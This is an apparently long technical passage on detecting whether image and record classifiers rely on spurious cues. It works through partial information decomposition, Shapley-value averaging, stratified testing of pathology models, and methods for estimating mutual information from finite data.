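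The text data were 5,201 passages from medical records, written by doctors and labelled by annotators for stigmatising language, such as "claims" where "says" would do. The three tasks concerned patients' credibility, their compliance with treatment, and their appearance or demeanour. Because it isn't clear whether the label depends on the text or the text on the label, the researchers calculated detectability both ways, and found little difference. In the compliance and appearance tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. The classifiers could still be unfair, because specialty can stand for both race and sex. The obstetrics patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Sex in the credibility task was the most detectable attribute in any of the three tasks. An earlier study of classifiers trained on the same data had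 found that, in that task, sex was the only demographic attribute one could recover from their internal representations better than a baseline.

The table, taken from the MIMIC-III database of intensive care patients, had 34,386 records and 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature, for example, appears in the data as a negative placeholder, and whether anyone took the patient's temperature may reflect the hospital's routine more than the patient's condition.

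Drenkow and colleagues compared these detectabilities with what a trained mortality classifier had encoded. They froze the classifier, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict each attribute. The two rankings of attributes agreed well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the kind of model used to measure detectability. This is good evidence that the audit predicts which attributes a classifier encodes. It doesn't show whether the classifier uses them to predict mortality, because the new layer only tests whether they can be recovered from the frozen layers.

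In the same comparison on skin images, the probe on the malignancy classifier recovered all seven attributes in the table above better than the auditor's own network did. For body location, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.624 for the probe and 0.288 for the auditor's network. This undermines the earlier claim by Pavlak and colleagues that a network trained directly on an attribute gives a strong upper bound on its detectability. The malignancy classifier had a stronger architecture, which may explain the gap. An auditor who uses a small network can therefore underestimate what a larger classifier will detect.

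### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Year, height and width have similar utilities, probably for the same reason. Because the auditor calculates utility for each attribute separately, it can't show whether they share a reason, or detect pairs of attributes that predict the class only together. Drenkow and colleagues exclude such pairs by assuming that any attribute related to the class has some mutual information with it.

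Partial information decomposition addresses both problems for two cues by splitting their joint information about the class into four parts:

I(Y;C,S) = Uni(Y:C|S) + Uni(Y:S|C) + Red(Y:C,S) + Syn(Y:C,S).

The first two terms are the unique information, what only the lesion or only the mark tells about the diagnosis. The redundant information is what either cue tells, and the synergistic information is what only the two together tell. Each cue's own mutual information is the sum of its unique part and the redundant part:

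I(Y;C) = Uni(Y:C|S) + Red(Y:C,S),

I(Y;S) = Uni(Y:S|C) + Red(Y:C,S).

These are three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information doesn't determine the parts. Someone has to define one of them. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014:

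Uni(Y:S|C) = min I_Q(Y;S|C).

The minimum is over all joint distributions Q in which each cue, on its own, has its real relation to the diagnosis. Only the relation between the two cues may differ from reality. If the mark adds no information about the diagnosis under some such Q once the lesion is known, then the mark has no unique information.

At hospital A, the calculation needs no computer. Take the mark and reverse its reading at random in one image out of nine. The result agrees with the diagnosis in

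(8/9) × 0.95 + (1/9) × 0.05 = 0.85

of images, exactly as often as the lesion does, among ill and healthy patients alike. So there is a Q in which the "lesion" is just a badly read mark. It adds nothing to the mark there, and therefore Uni(Y:C|S) = 0 bits. The other parts follow from the values worked out earlier, 0.390 bits for the lesion, 0.714 for the mark and 0.795 for both.

| Part | Calculation | Bits |
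| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique to the lesion C | from the definition | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.390 − 0 | 0.390 |
| Unique to the mark S | 0.714 − 0.390 | 0.323 |
| Synergistic | 0.795 − 0.323 − 0.390 | 0.081 |

(The third line is 0.323 and not 0.324 because of rounding.) The lesion has no unique information about the illness, even though a classifier gains 0.081 bits by adding it to the mark in the actual images. The definition of unique information doesn't depend on that gain, which counts as synergy. Conditional mutual information includes both unique and synergistic information, so the mark's value of 0.405 bits given the lesion is 0.323 unique plus 0.081 synergistic. The Shapley rule described earlier divides the same joint information between the cues without showing how much of it overlaps.

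### Unique information as a measure of spuriousness

Halder and colleagues propose the unique information in the spurious cue, Uni(Y:S|C), as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. They base their argument on Blackwell sufficiency, an idea from statistical decision theory. One cue is sufficient for another if some random garbling of the first reproduces the second's relation to the class, as with the misread mark. Someone who has the sufficient cue can then make any decision about the class at least as well as someone who has only the other cue. The spurious cue's unique information is zero exactly when the core cue is sufficient for it. This unique information never exceeds the spurious cue's mutual information with the class, never falls when someone adds a spurious cue, and never rises when someone adds a core cue.

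Halder and colleagues conclude that positive unique information makes the spurious cue indispensable and pushes a model to use it. This is reasonable for a classifier that has to choose between the two cues. But a classifier normally has both, and it may then rely on the spurious cue even when that cue's unique information is zero. Suppose the mark at hospital A agreed with the diagnosis in 85% of images, just like the lesion. Each cue would be sufficient for the other, and the dataset's spuriousness would be zero. The ideal classifier would still give the mark as much weight as the lesion, because the two together carry 0.599 bits about the diagnosis and either alone carries 0.390. Where they disagreed, it would put the probability of illness at 0.5.

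Halder and colleagues compared the measure with trained classifiers on two image datasets. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, most of them in front of the matching background. Dominoes shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and the digit usually indicates the vehicle. It has two versions with different degrees of bias. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 on each dataset and recorded its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the combination of class and cue where it does worst, such as water birds on land.

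They did this for the unbalanced data and for three altered versions. One version has equal numbers of images in all four combinations. In the other two, each image has a mixed background, which is the sum of two backgrounds in one version and half of each in the other. To estimate unique information, they separated the bird from the background, used a neural network to compress each into a small number of clusters, counted how often the clusters occurred together with each class, and solved the minimisation numerically.

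| | Unbalanced | Balanced | Summed | Half and half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, unique bits in background | 0.167 | 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 29.75% | 86.60% | 89.88% | 92.99% |
| Dominoes 1.0, unique bits in digit | 0.173 | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Dominoes 1.0, worst-group accuracy | 90.73% | 91.42% | 94.67% | 96.45% |
| Dominoes 2.0, unique bits in digit | 0.562 | 0.246 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
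| Dominoes 2.0, worst-group accuracy | 79.79% | 86.94% | 85.51% | 87.35% |

Within each dataset, the unbalanced version has the most unique information and the lowest worst-group accuracy, which Halder and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Heatmaps of individual images are consistent with this, highlighting the background more after unbalanced training and the bird or vehicle more after balanced training.

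The relation doesn't hold between datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same unique information, but their worst-group accuracies are 61 percentage points apart. Dominoes 2.0 has more than three times as much unique information as Waterbirds, yet its accuracy is far better. One likely reason is that a network pretrained on photographs can tell cars from trucks more easily than water birds from land birds, and unique information, like mutual information, doesn't measure how hard a cue is to extract. So the measure may help compare two versions of one dataset, but a value of 0.17 bits doesn't predict much on its own.

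Some of the estimates can't be right. In the balanced version of Dominoes 2.0, the digit should carry no information about the vehicle, so its unique information should also be zero. The estimate is 0.246 bits, so either the balancing failed, the digits differ in some other way, or the estimator is off by a quarter of a bit. In balanced Waterbirds, the four parts add up to 0.035 bits, but a network that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group must extract at least 0.43 bits about the class when the classes are equally common. The clusters have evidently lost over nine-tenths of what the pictures show about the bird. This also casts doubt on the result for the unbalanced data, where the bird is estimated to carry only 0.006 bits about its own type. The background may look more informative partly because the compression preserves blue water and green land better than the shape of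 a beak. Information is generally hard to estimate in high-dimensional data, and Halder and colleagues warn that a small change in the dataset can greatly affect the values.

### Opportunity and use

Even a perfect audit of the data shows only which cues a classifier could use. Lapuschkin and colleagues' two horse classifiers learned from the same photographs, so an audit would have given the source tag the same scores for both, although only one of them relied on the tag.

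Both audit papers acknowledge this and present their results as hypotheses for later tests, which seems the right way to use them. Ranking the attributes in the ISIC records takes far less time than painting out each one would, and the ranking put image height, which few people would have suspected, near the top. However, the ranking can only include attributes that someone has recorded, and the decomposition also requires someone to sort the cues into core and spurious first.

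### When definitions of redundancy disagree

The values in a decomposition also depend on the definition used. A simpler definition than Bertschinger's sets the redundant information to the smaller of the two cues' mutual informations with the class. At hospital A, this also gives 0.390 bits, and all four parts stay the same.

The rules differ when neither cue is a noisier version of the other. Suppose half the patients are ill. A lesion appears in half of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones, while a mark appears on all of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. Each cue alone carries 0.311 bits about the diagnosis, and together they carry 0.5 bits.

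| Bits | Bertschinger and colleagues | Smaller mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique to the lesion | 0.189 | 0 |
| Unique to the mark | 0.189 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.123 | 0.311 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0.189 |

Both columns satisfy all the equations above. By Halder and colleagues' measure, the spuriousness of this dataset is 0.189 bits under the first rule and zero under the second. The first rule seems more sensible here because the cues identify different patients. A visible lesion proves that the patient is ill, and a missing mark proves that the patient is healthy. The second, simpler rule compares only amounts of information, so it counts equal amounts as the same information.

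## Can dependence show use when cues are correlated?

Critics of observational measures object that dependence can't show which of two correlated cues a classifier uses. Defenders reply that conditioning separates the cues. Whether it can depends on how often the cues disagree in the dataset.

If the lesion C and the mark S agreed in every image at hospital A, both conditional values would be zero, as noted earlier. The reason is that anyone who knows C then also knows S, so H(f|C,S), H(f|C) and H(f|S) are all equal, and

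I(f;S|C) = H(f|C) − H(f|C,S) = 0,

I(f;C|S) = H(f|S) − H(f|C,S) = 0.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it holds whichever cue the classifier uses.

A better formula wouldn't help, for the same reason as with the two scanner marks earlier. A classifier that copies the mark and one that copies the lesion would produce the same data, however many images there were. In statistical terms, the cue the classifier uses is not identifiable.

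### Images in which the cues disagree

At the real hospital A, the cues disagree in 18.5% of images. Half of these show a mark without a lesion, and half show a lesion without a mark. The mark copier and the lesion copier make opposite decisions on these images and identical decisions on the rest, so only the images where the cues disagree provide evidence about which cue a classifier uses.

When the cues disagree less often, conditional mutual information shrinks even if the classifier stays the same. For the classifier that copies the mark, I(f;S|C) equals H(S|C), the uncertainty about the mark that remains once the lesion is known. The table assumes that each cue appears in half of the images.

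| Images in which the cues disagree | 18.5% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I(f;S\|C) for the mark copier, in bits | 0.691 | 0.286 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Information flow from the mark, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A low conditional value can therefore mean that the classifier hardly uses the mark, or that the mark rarely varies independently of the lesion. Dividing by H(S|C) removes this ambiguity. The result is 1 in every column except the last, where it is undefined (0/0). Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a similar correction for squared error, proposed by Verdinelli and Wasserman. It divides a cue's score by the part of the cue's variance that the other cues can't predict.

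Ordinary images can even reveal the effect of an intervention, provided that every combination of cues occurs and that someone has recorded every cue the classifier uses. In that case,

p(f|do(c)) = Σ p(s) p(f|c,s),

where the sum runs over the values of the mark, and everything on the right comes from counting. Take the classifier that requires both cues. With a lesion present, it says "ill" in all images with the mark and in none without it, so painting a lesion into every image would make it say "ill" half the time. Painting every lesion out would make it never say "ill". These two proportions give the flow of 0.311 bits calculated earlier, although nobody has painted anything.

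Li and colleagues build their definition of shortcut bias on conflicts between cues, using pairs of images. One set of pairs, Ω_S, contains images that differ in the mark but not in the lesion. The other, Ω_C, contains images that differ in the lesion but not in the mark. For each set, they calculate

A(Ω) = share of pairs with the same output − share of pairs with the same correct class,

and the shortcut bias of the mark relative to the lesion is

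[A(Ω_C) − A(Ω_S)] / 2.

Every pair in either set includes exactly one image whose cues disagree, so if the cues always agree, both sets are empty and the bias is undefined.

At hospital A, 23.5% of randomly drawn image pairs in Ω_S have the same diagnosis, compared with 76.5% of those in Ω_C. The mark copier's outputs never match in Ω_S and always match in Ω_C, so its bias is [(1 − 0.765) − (0 − 0.235)] / 2 = 0.235. The same formula gives −0.765 for the lesion copier, which makes the lesion the shortcut.

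This odd result comes from subtracting the matches between correct classes. At hospital A, the diagnosis follows the mark more closely than the lesion, so the definition counts reliance on the lesion as the greater error. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a core feature to match the class in every case. To find out only which cue the classifier uses, an investigator can leave out the subtraction and compare how often the outputs match in the two sets. The difference is 1 for the classifier that copies the mark and −1 for the one that copies the lesion.

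### What to put in place of a missing cue

The same dispute arises in another form with Shapley scores such as SAGE, because computing them requires choosing how to fill in a missing cue. Conditional averaging uses values that occur alongside the visible cues, while marginal averaging draws values from the whole dataset.

Suppose we want to divide the credit for the output "ill" between a lesion and a mark in the same image. The mark copier outputs "ill" 50% of the time when neither cue is known and 100% of the time when both are, so there are 50 percentage points to divide. When only the lesion is known, conditional averaging fills in a mark 81.5% of the time. The lesion therefore gets 31.5 points if it is revealed first and none if it is revealed second, for an average of 15.75. Marginal averaging fills in a mark only 50% of the time, so the lesion gets no credit in either order.

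| Points for mark / points for lesion | Conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A, classifier copies the mark | 34.25 / 15.75 | 50 / 0 |
| Cues always agree, classifier copies the mark | 25 / 25 | 50 / 0 |
| Cues always agree, classifier copies the lesion | 25 / 25 | 0 / 50 |

Marginal averaging distinguishes the last two classifiers because it runs them on images with a lesion and no mark, which never occur in that dataset. It is therefore not an observational measure.

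*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives a causal argument for marginal averaging. The direct causes of a classifier's output are the numbers it receives, and we can set one of them without changing the others, even if the things they represent are linked in the world. Marginal averaging gives the effect of this intervention by averaging over the other inputs with their usual frequencies. The paper concludes that nobody should use conditional averaging when features are correlated.

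The opposing argument is that the classifier's behaviour on impossible inputs may be meaningless. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that marginal averaging runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. If the training data never included a lesion without a mark, training did not determine how the classifier should respond to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland reject marginal averaging in risk management for this reason and warn that it can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

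The survey also describes a compromise that measures the effect of interventions but fills in missing features only with realistic values. This can work at hospital A, where all four combinations of cues occur. But if the cues always agree, the only realistic way to complete an image with a lesion is to add a mark, so the compromise can't distinguish the two copiers either.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is explicit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the marginal question is how the prediction would change if someone set a feature to a baseline value, and the conditional question is how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the popular labels "true to the model" for marginal averaging and "true to the data" for conditional averaging.

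Which version is more useful depends on who needs the explanation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends the marginal version for a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly improve the chance of a loan. It also combines the two versions in one decomposition, to explain both the model and the dependencies between features. An investigator of discrimination may want the conditional version. In redlining, a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A model can do this without receiving an applicant's race, in which case race has no direct effect on its output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that a conditional score can still credit such a feature, which is useful to anyone looking for proxies.

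That paper finds serious problems with both methods. Conditional averaging requires a model of how the features are related, and marginal averaging requires unrealistic inputs. Another consideration is whether the people who use the scores understand them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts working on fraud or risk gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing feature independently of all the others. This variant creates even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

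Marginal averaging is the better choice for determining whether the classifier uses the lesion. The 15.75 points for the lesion correctly describe what we learn about the output from seeing a lesion, but they don't describe anything the classifier does with it. The objection about unrealistic inputs limits what we can conclude from a positive score, because the score may reflect behaviour that no real patient would trigger.

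### The minimal axiom

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach a similar preference by a different route. They start from the requirement described earlier, which they call the minimal axiom. In symbols, with ψ for the importance of a cue X_j,

ψ(X_j) = 0 if and only if X_j and Y are independent given all the other cues.

In their example of two correlated cues, of which only the first affects the target, we can calculate how far SAGE departs from the axiom. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, the loss is squared error, there is no noise, and the target's variance is 1. The first cue alone predicts all of the variance, so its predictive power is 1. The second alone predicts 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance. With conditional averaging, SAGE gives the first cue (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82 and the second (0.36 + 0) / 2 = 0.18, or 18% of the credit, although the ideal model never uses the second cue.

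Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that marginal SAGE satisfies the axiom and conditional SAGE fails it, under standard assumptions about noise and loss. The ideal model ignores a cue that adds nothing to the others. Under marginal averaging, revealing such a cue doesn't change the values drawn for the other cues, so the output stays the same. Under conditional averaging, revealing it changes the values filled in for cues correlated with it, so the output can change.

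Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that permutation importance, the shuffling score that Covert and colleagues compared with SAGE, also satisfies the axiom. This contradicts Ewald and colleagues, who argued that shuffling is unsuitable for testing whether a feature adds information beyond the others. In a simulation with ten correlated features and 5,000 samples, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that the measures that satisfied the axiom gave a useless feature a score of about zero, while conditional SAGE and models trained on a single feature gave it a positive score.

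The same measures disagreed about the year feature in bicycle-hire data. That result is weaker because nobody knows the correct answer, and all the models might have missed a real effect. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an artificial useless feature correlated with the real ones, and got the same pattern.

However, the axiom is about the target, not any particular classifier. At hospital A, the lesion adds 0.081 bits about the diagnosis once the mark is known, so the axiom requires a positive score for it. Marginal averaging gives the lesion a score of zero for the classifier that copies the mark. That score is correct for the classifier, but it would be wrong for a researcher who wanted to know whether lesions help predict illness. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are interested in this second question and treat the trained model as a substitute for the process that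 generated the data.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) also aims to describe the relation between features and the real outcome. It argues that conditioning on other features can create misleading associations, as in the earlier example of injuries and infections among patients who died, and proposes intervening on those features instead. An investigator can see how such interventions affect a classifier's output by changing the input, but estimating how they affect a patient's illness requires assumptions about what causes what.

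### Encoding a cue without using it

When cues are correlated, a probe of the network's internal activations may recover both the mark and the lesion, but this doesn't show which of them the output depends on.

This matters especially for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A hospital can freeze such a model and train two small classifiers on its representation, one to detect illness and one to identify the scanner. Both classifiers receive the same encoded cues but use them differently.

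*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies and discusses reliance on shortcuts as one type of failure. Its comparisons are based on systems that shared a pretrained model, yet no adaptation method was consistently best, and results varied with the task, the data and the evaluation. This is only indirect evidence about encoding and use, because the studies compared performance, not dependence on particular cues. But it suggests that a description of the pretrained model isn't enough to predict how the adapted system will behave.

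Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) examined the role of different layers more directly in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10. The digit almost always indicated the photograph's class in the "skewed" training set and was unrelated to the class in the "clean" set. They used similar pairs of datasets for birds on matching backgrounds and for hair colour in portraits. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks of layers.

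They then asked how much of the damage from skewed training would remain if some blocks had learned from clean images instead. Write er for the error rate on clean test images, and call a network "mixed" if it keeps some blocks from skewed training while the rest learn from clean images. The extra error splits into two parts:

er(skewed) − er(clean) = [er(skewed) − er(mixed)] + [er(mixed) − er(clean)].

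Only the first part disappears when the other blocks learn from clean images. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the second part, which remains, to core features that the kept blocks have lost. They found that no single block from skewed training preserved all the extra error. So even if a block has learned from images with a misleading digit, the complete network can make fewer of the resulting mistakes, because the other blocks process its output differently.

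They also found that early layers mainly contributed to what they call spurious feature encoding, while deep layers mainly contributed to forgetting core features. They measure this encoding as the extra error on clean images when the remaining blocks learn from skewed data on top of skewed blocks instead of clean ones. Even a digit that a probe could recover perfectly would score zero if it caused no extra error, so the experiments don't directly show a cue that the network encodes but doesn't use. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, in which removing features that mattered only to a probe changed few answers, is closer to a direct test.

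If the deep layers have discarded the information about a lesion, retraining only the last layer can't recover it, by the data processing inequality. A hospital that discovers that its classifier relies on a shortcut may therefore have to retrain more of the network.

### Stratifying patients is conditioning by hand

Medical researchers often deal with correlated cues by dividing patients into groups. Dawood, Branson and colleagues published an example in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026. They studied networks that examine microscope images of tumours and predict biomarkers, such as mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, they analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

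One of the biomarkers, a mutation in the BRAF gene, often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which a tumour accumulates errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict the mutation by recognising the visible signs of MSI. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested networks within groups of similar patients, such as only those with MSI-positive tumours or only those with high-grade breast cancers. They concluded that the networks depended on correlated biomarkers and obvious tissue features.

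Testing within groups is conditioning by hand. If M is the MSI status, then

I(f;Y|M) = Σ p(m) I(f;Y|M=m).

The right-hand side is the average of the information within each group, weighted by group size. The Warwick researchers made the same kind of comparison using a measure of accuracy instead of bits. The conditioning here applies to the information between the output and the correct class, so the test shows whether the network still predicts the mutation when MSI provides no information.

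The choice of score matters. At hospital A, the mark takes the place of MSI, and the lesion takes the place of the mutation's own visible signs. The table compares the mark copier with the lesion copier, first on all patients and then within groups with the same mark value.

| Predicting the diagnosis | Accuracy | AUC | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the mark, all patients | 95% | 0.95 | 0.714 |
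| Copies the mark, within groups | 95% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Copies the lesion, all patients | 85% | 0.85 | 0.390 |
| Copies the lesion, within groups | 85% | 0.85 | 0.081 |

The mark copier's accuracy doesn't fall. Among patients with the mark it always predicts "ill", and 95% of them are ill. Its AUC drops to 0.5 because it can't rank one patient above another within a group. Unlike accuracy, the number of bits falls even for the lesion copier, which never uses the mark. Once we know the mark, only 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis remain, so no classifier could provide more than that.

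The AUC distinguishes the two classifiers here because the lesion is equally reliable with and without the mark. In real tumours, a mutation's visible signs may be fainter in one group than in another, which could lower accuracy even for a network that uses the right signs. A large fall in accuracy within groups is good evidence that a network depends on the correlated biomarker, but fainter signs may explain part of the fall.

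The researchers also compared the networks with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For some biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone. Branson, a co-author at the drug company GSK, argues that a model is no advance unless it provides information beyond the grade. In the notation above, that information is I(f;Y|G), where G is the grade. If it were zero, the network could not predict the biomarker better than the best rule based on grade. A five-point advantage, if it isn't due to chance, therefore suggests that the network adds information beyond the grade. That information could still come from another correlated biomarker rather than from the biomarker's own signs.

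Stratification, like any form of conditioning, requires the cues to disagree in some cases. Patients with only a BRAF mutation or only MSI are the most informative for testing whether a network recognises the mutation separately from MSI. If every MSI-positive tumour had the mutation and no other tumour did, each MSI group would contain only one class, and the AUC within it would be undefined.

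## Can the quantities be estimated from finite data?

We calculated the values for hospital A from probabilities that we chose. An investigator at a real hospital has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of images, so the result can be wrong even if the definition and the arithmetic are correct.

Suppose an investigator wants to measure how much a classifier's decisions depend on image brightness. She divides the brightness scale into ten bins, sorts 100 images into them and counts how many the classifier labels "ill" in each bin. Suppose the classifier labels half of all images "ill" and its decisions don't depend on brightness, so the true mutual information is zero. Each bin contains about ten images, and by chance the classifier will label seven out of ten "ill" in one bin and three out of ten in another. In a bin with seven, the entropy of the decision seems to be 0.881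 bits instead of 1, so brightness seems to provide 0.119 bits. Other bins can't cancel this error, because mutual information calculated from counts is never negative.

For two independent variables with a and b possible values, the average result from N images is approximately

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

This follows from a standard result in statistics. Multiplying the estimate by 2N ln 2 gives a test statistic that approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so for ten bins, two decisions and 100 images, the average estimate is about 9 / (200 × 0.693) = 0.065 bits.

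For a cue with ten bins, the bias falls from 0.065 bits with 100 images to 0.0065 bits with 1,000. For a yes-or-no cue, it is only 0.007 bits with 100 images. A useless ten-bin cue would therefore usually rank above a yes-or-no cue that carries 0.03 bits if both were estimated from 100 images. Conditioning on another cue with ten values increases the bias further, so the investigator would need 1,000 images to bring it back down to 0.065 bits.

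More bins increase the bias until every image has its own bin, and then the estimate is 1 bit for any classifier that labels half the images "ill". Too few bins can hide a real dependence. The earlier classifier that labels the darkest and brightest thirds of images "ill" has a true value of 0.918 bits, but with only two equally full bins the estimate would be about zero. Rare cues can also make estimates too low. If a classifier copies a cue that appears in 1% of images, the true value is 0.081 bits, but there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 images won't include the cue.

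### Baselines and intervals

To get a baseline, the investigator randomly reassigns the classifier's decisions among the images, which destroys any dependence on brightness, and repeats the calculation. After a thousand shuffles, she has a distribution of the values that chance alone produces. In this example, its average is about 0.065 bits, and 5% of its values are above 0.122 bits. About 13% of shuffles would give a value of 0.10 bits or more, so an estimate of 0.10 bits from the real decisions would be weak evidence of reliance.

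To test conditional mutual information, a researcher has to shuffle only among images with the same value of the other cue. Otherwise shuffling also destroys the dependence she is trying to control for.

The shuffled values describe the case of no dependence, so their spread isn't a confidence interval for a cue that matters. Each image contributes log₂ [p(f,c) / (p(f)p(c))] to the average. For yes-or-no variables and a reasonably large sample, the standard error is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √N. For the lesion and the classifier that copies the mark, the contribution is 0.705 bits when lesion and decision agree and −1.434 bits when they disagree. The standard deviation is 0.831 bits, so with 400 images the 95% interval is 0.309 ± 0.081 bits. The bias is only 0.002 bits here, so chance variation is the main source of error.

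Researchers often compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the data with replacement. This is risky for mutual information because repeated images inflate the estimated dependence. With the ten bins, each bootstrap sample would add roughly 0.065 bits of bias.

A safer method is to see how the estimate changes with less data. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) recommend dividing the data into one to ten equal parts, estimating the information in each part, and plotting the results against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, it can be extended to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. For 1,000 images in ten bins, the average estimate for a useless cue would be 0.0065 bits from the whole set, 0.013 from halves and 0.0195 from thirds, so the extended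 line would give the correct value of zero bits. The scatter between the parts provides an interval for the estimate. If the points don't lie on a line, Abdelaleem and colleagues advise reporting that the estimation failed.

### Nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures

For continuous variables, the result depends on where the investigator puts the edges of the bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins by using distances between data points. Their estimator, KSG, has three steps. For brightness and the classifier's probability of illness, they are:

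1. Plot each image as a point with these two coordinates, and find the distance from each point to its kth nearest neighbour. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in brightness and in probability.
2. For each point, count how many others are closer than that distance in brightness alone (n_x) and in probability alone (n_y).
3. Calculate ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

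The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.443 bits.

Unless k is very small, each point therefore contributes roughly log [kN / (n_x n_y)], which compares how crowded its neighbourhood is with how crowded it would be if the variables were independent. With 1,000 images and k = 20, a point with n_x = 200 and n_y = 100 contributes about 0 bits, and one with n_x = 100 and n_y = 100 contributes about 1 bit. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that if the two separate entropies and the joint entropy were each estimated on their own, their biases probably wouldn't cancel.

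In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, KSG gave zero on average for independent variables, whatever their individual distributions. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) presents another nearest-neighbour method, which covers the common case where some cues are yes-or-no and others are continuous.

Duplicate values can significantly bias KSG estimates unless the user handles them, for example by adding a little noise, according to *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper on molecular clouds in space. Duplicates are common in classifier outputs, since a confident classifier may give hundreds of images a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. Bootstrapping also creates them. In *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, Piras, Peiris and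 colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment with 200 pairs of numbers that had a correlation of 0.6 and a true mutual information of 0.322 bits. When they bootstrapped the data, the average KSG estimate was wrong by a factor of four.

Their own estimator, GMM-MI, models the data as a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It adds clouds until the mixture stops improving at predicting held-out data. It then refits the mixture to bootstrapped samples, calculates the mutual information of each fitted mixture, and reports the average and standard deviation. Repeated points do little harm because a smooth cloud can't fit them individually. In the same bootstrap experiment, the estimate agreed with the true value.

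Piras and colleagues also ran GMM-MI 500 times on samples of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 pairs. Its average error approached zero as the samples grew, and was always well below the reported standard deviation. These tests only involved pairs of single numbers, which is enough for one cue and one output probability. A mixture model fitted to whole images or large internal representations would have far more parameters.

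### Neural estimators and their ceilings

For high-dimensional data, researchers often train a neural network T to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. In a real pair, an image goes with its own internal representation, and in a shuffled pair it goes with the representation of another image. MINE, the best-known method of this kind, uses the inequality

I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T],

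and trains T to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The inequality is exact for true averages, but the investigator has only sample averages. Because the last term averages an exponential, a few very rare shuffled pairs can dominate it. If they don't occur in the sample, the result is too high. T can also memorise the training pairs, which has the same effect.

InfoNCE is more stable. It takes a batch of K real pairs and measures how well the network can pick out each image's own representation among the K representations in the batch:

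average of log₂ [e^T(x_i,z_i) / ((1/K) Σ e^T(x_i,z_j))].

The numerator is also one of the K terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. For a batch of 256, the limit is 8 bits, however large the true value is. An estimate just under 8 bits therefore suggests only that the true value may be higher. The limit doesn't matter for a yes-or-no cue, which can't carry more than 1 bit.

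For such a cue there is a simpler method, which is to train a small classifier to predict the cue from the output. The inequality behind L2X gives a lower bound here too:

I(f;C) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy of the prediction.

If the investigator measures the cross-entropy on new images, a badly trained predictor makes the estimate too low, apart from chance variation. For the classifier that copies the mark, a predictor that gives the correct probability of a lesion, 0.815 or 0.185, yields the exact value of 0.309 bits. An overconfident predictor that gives 0.9 or 0.1 yields 0.262 bits.

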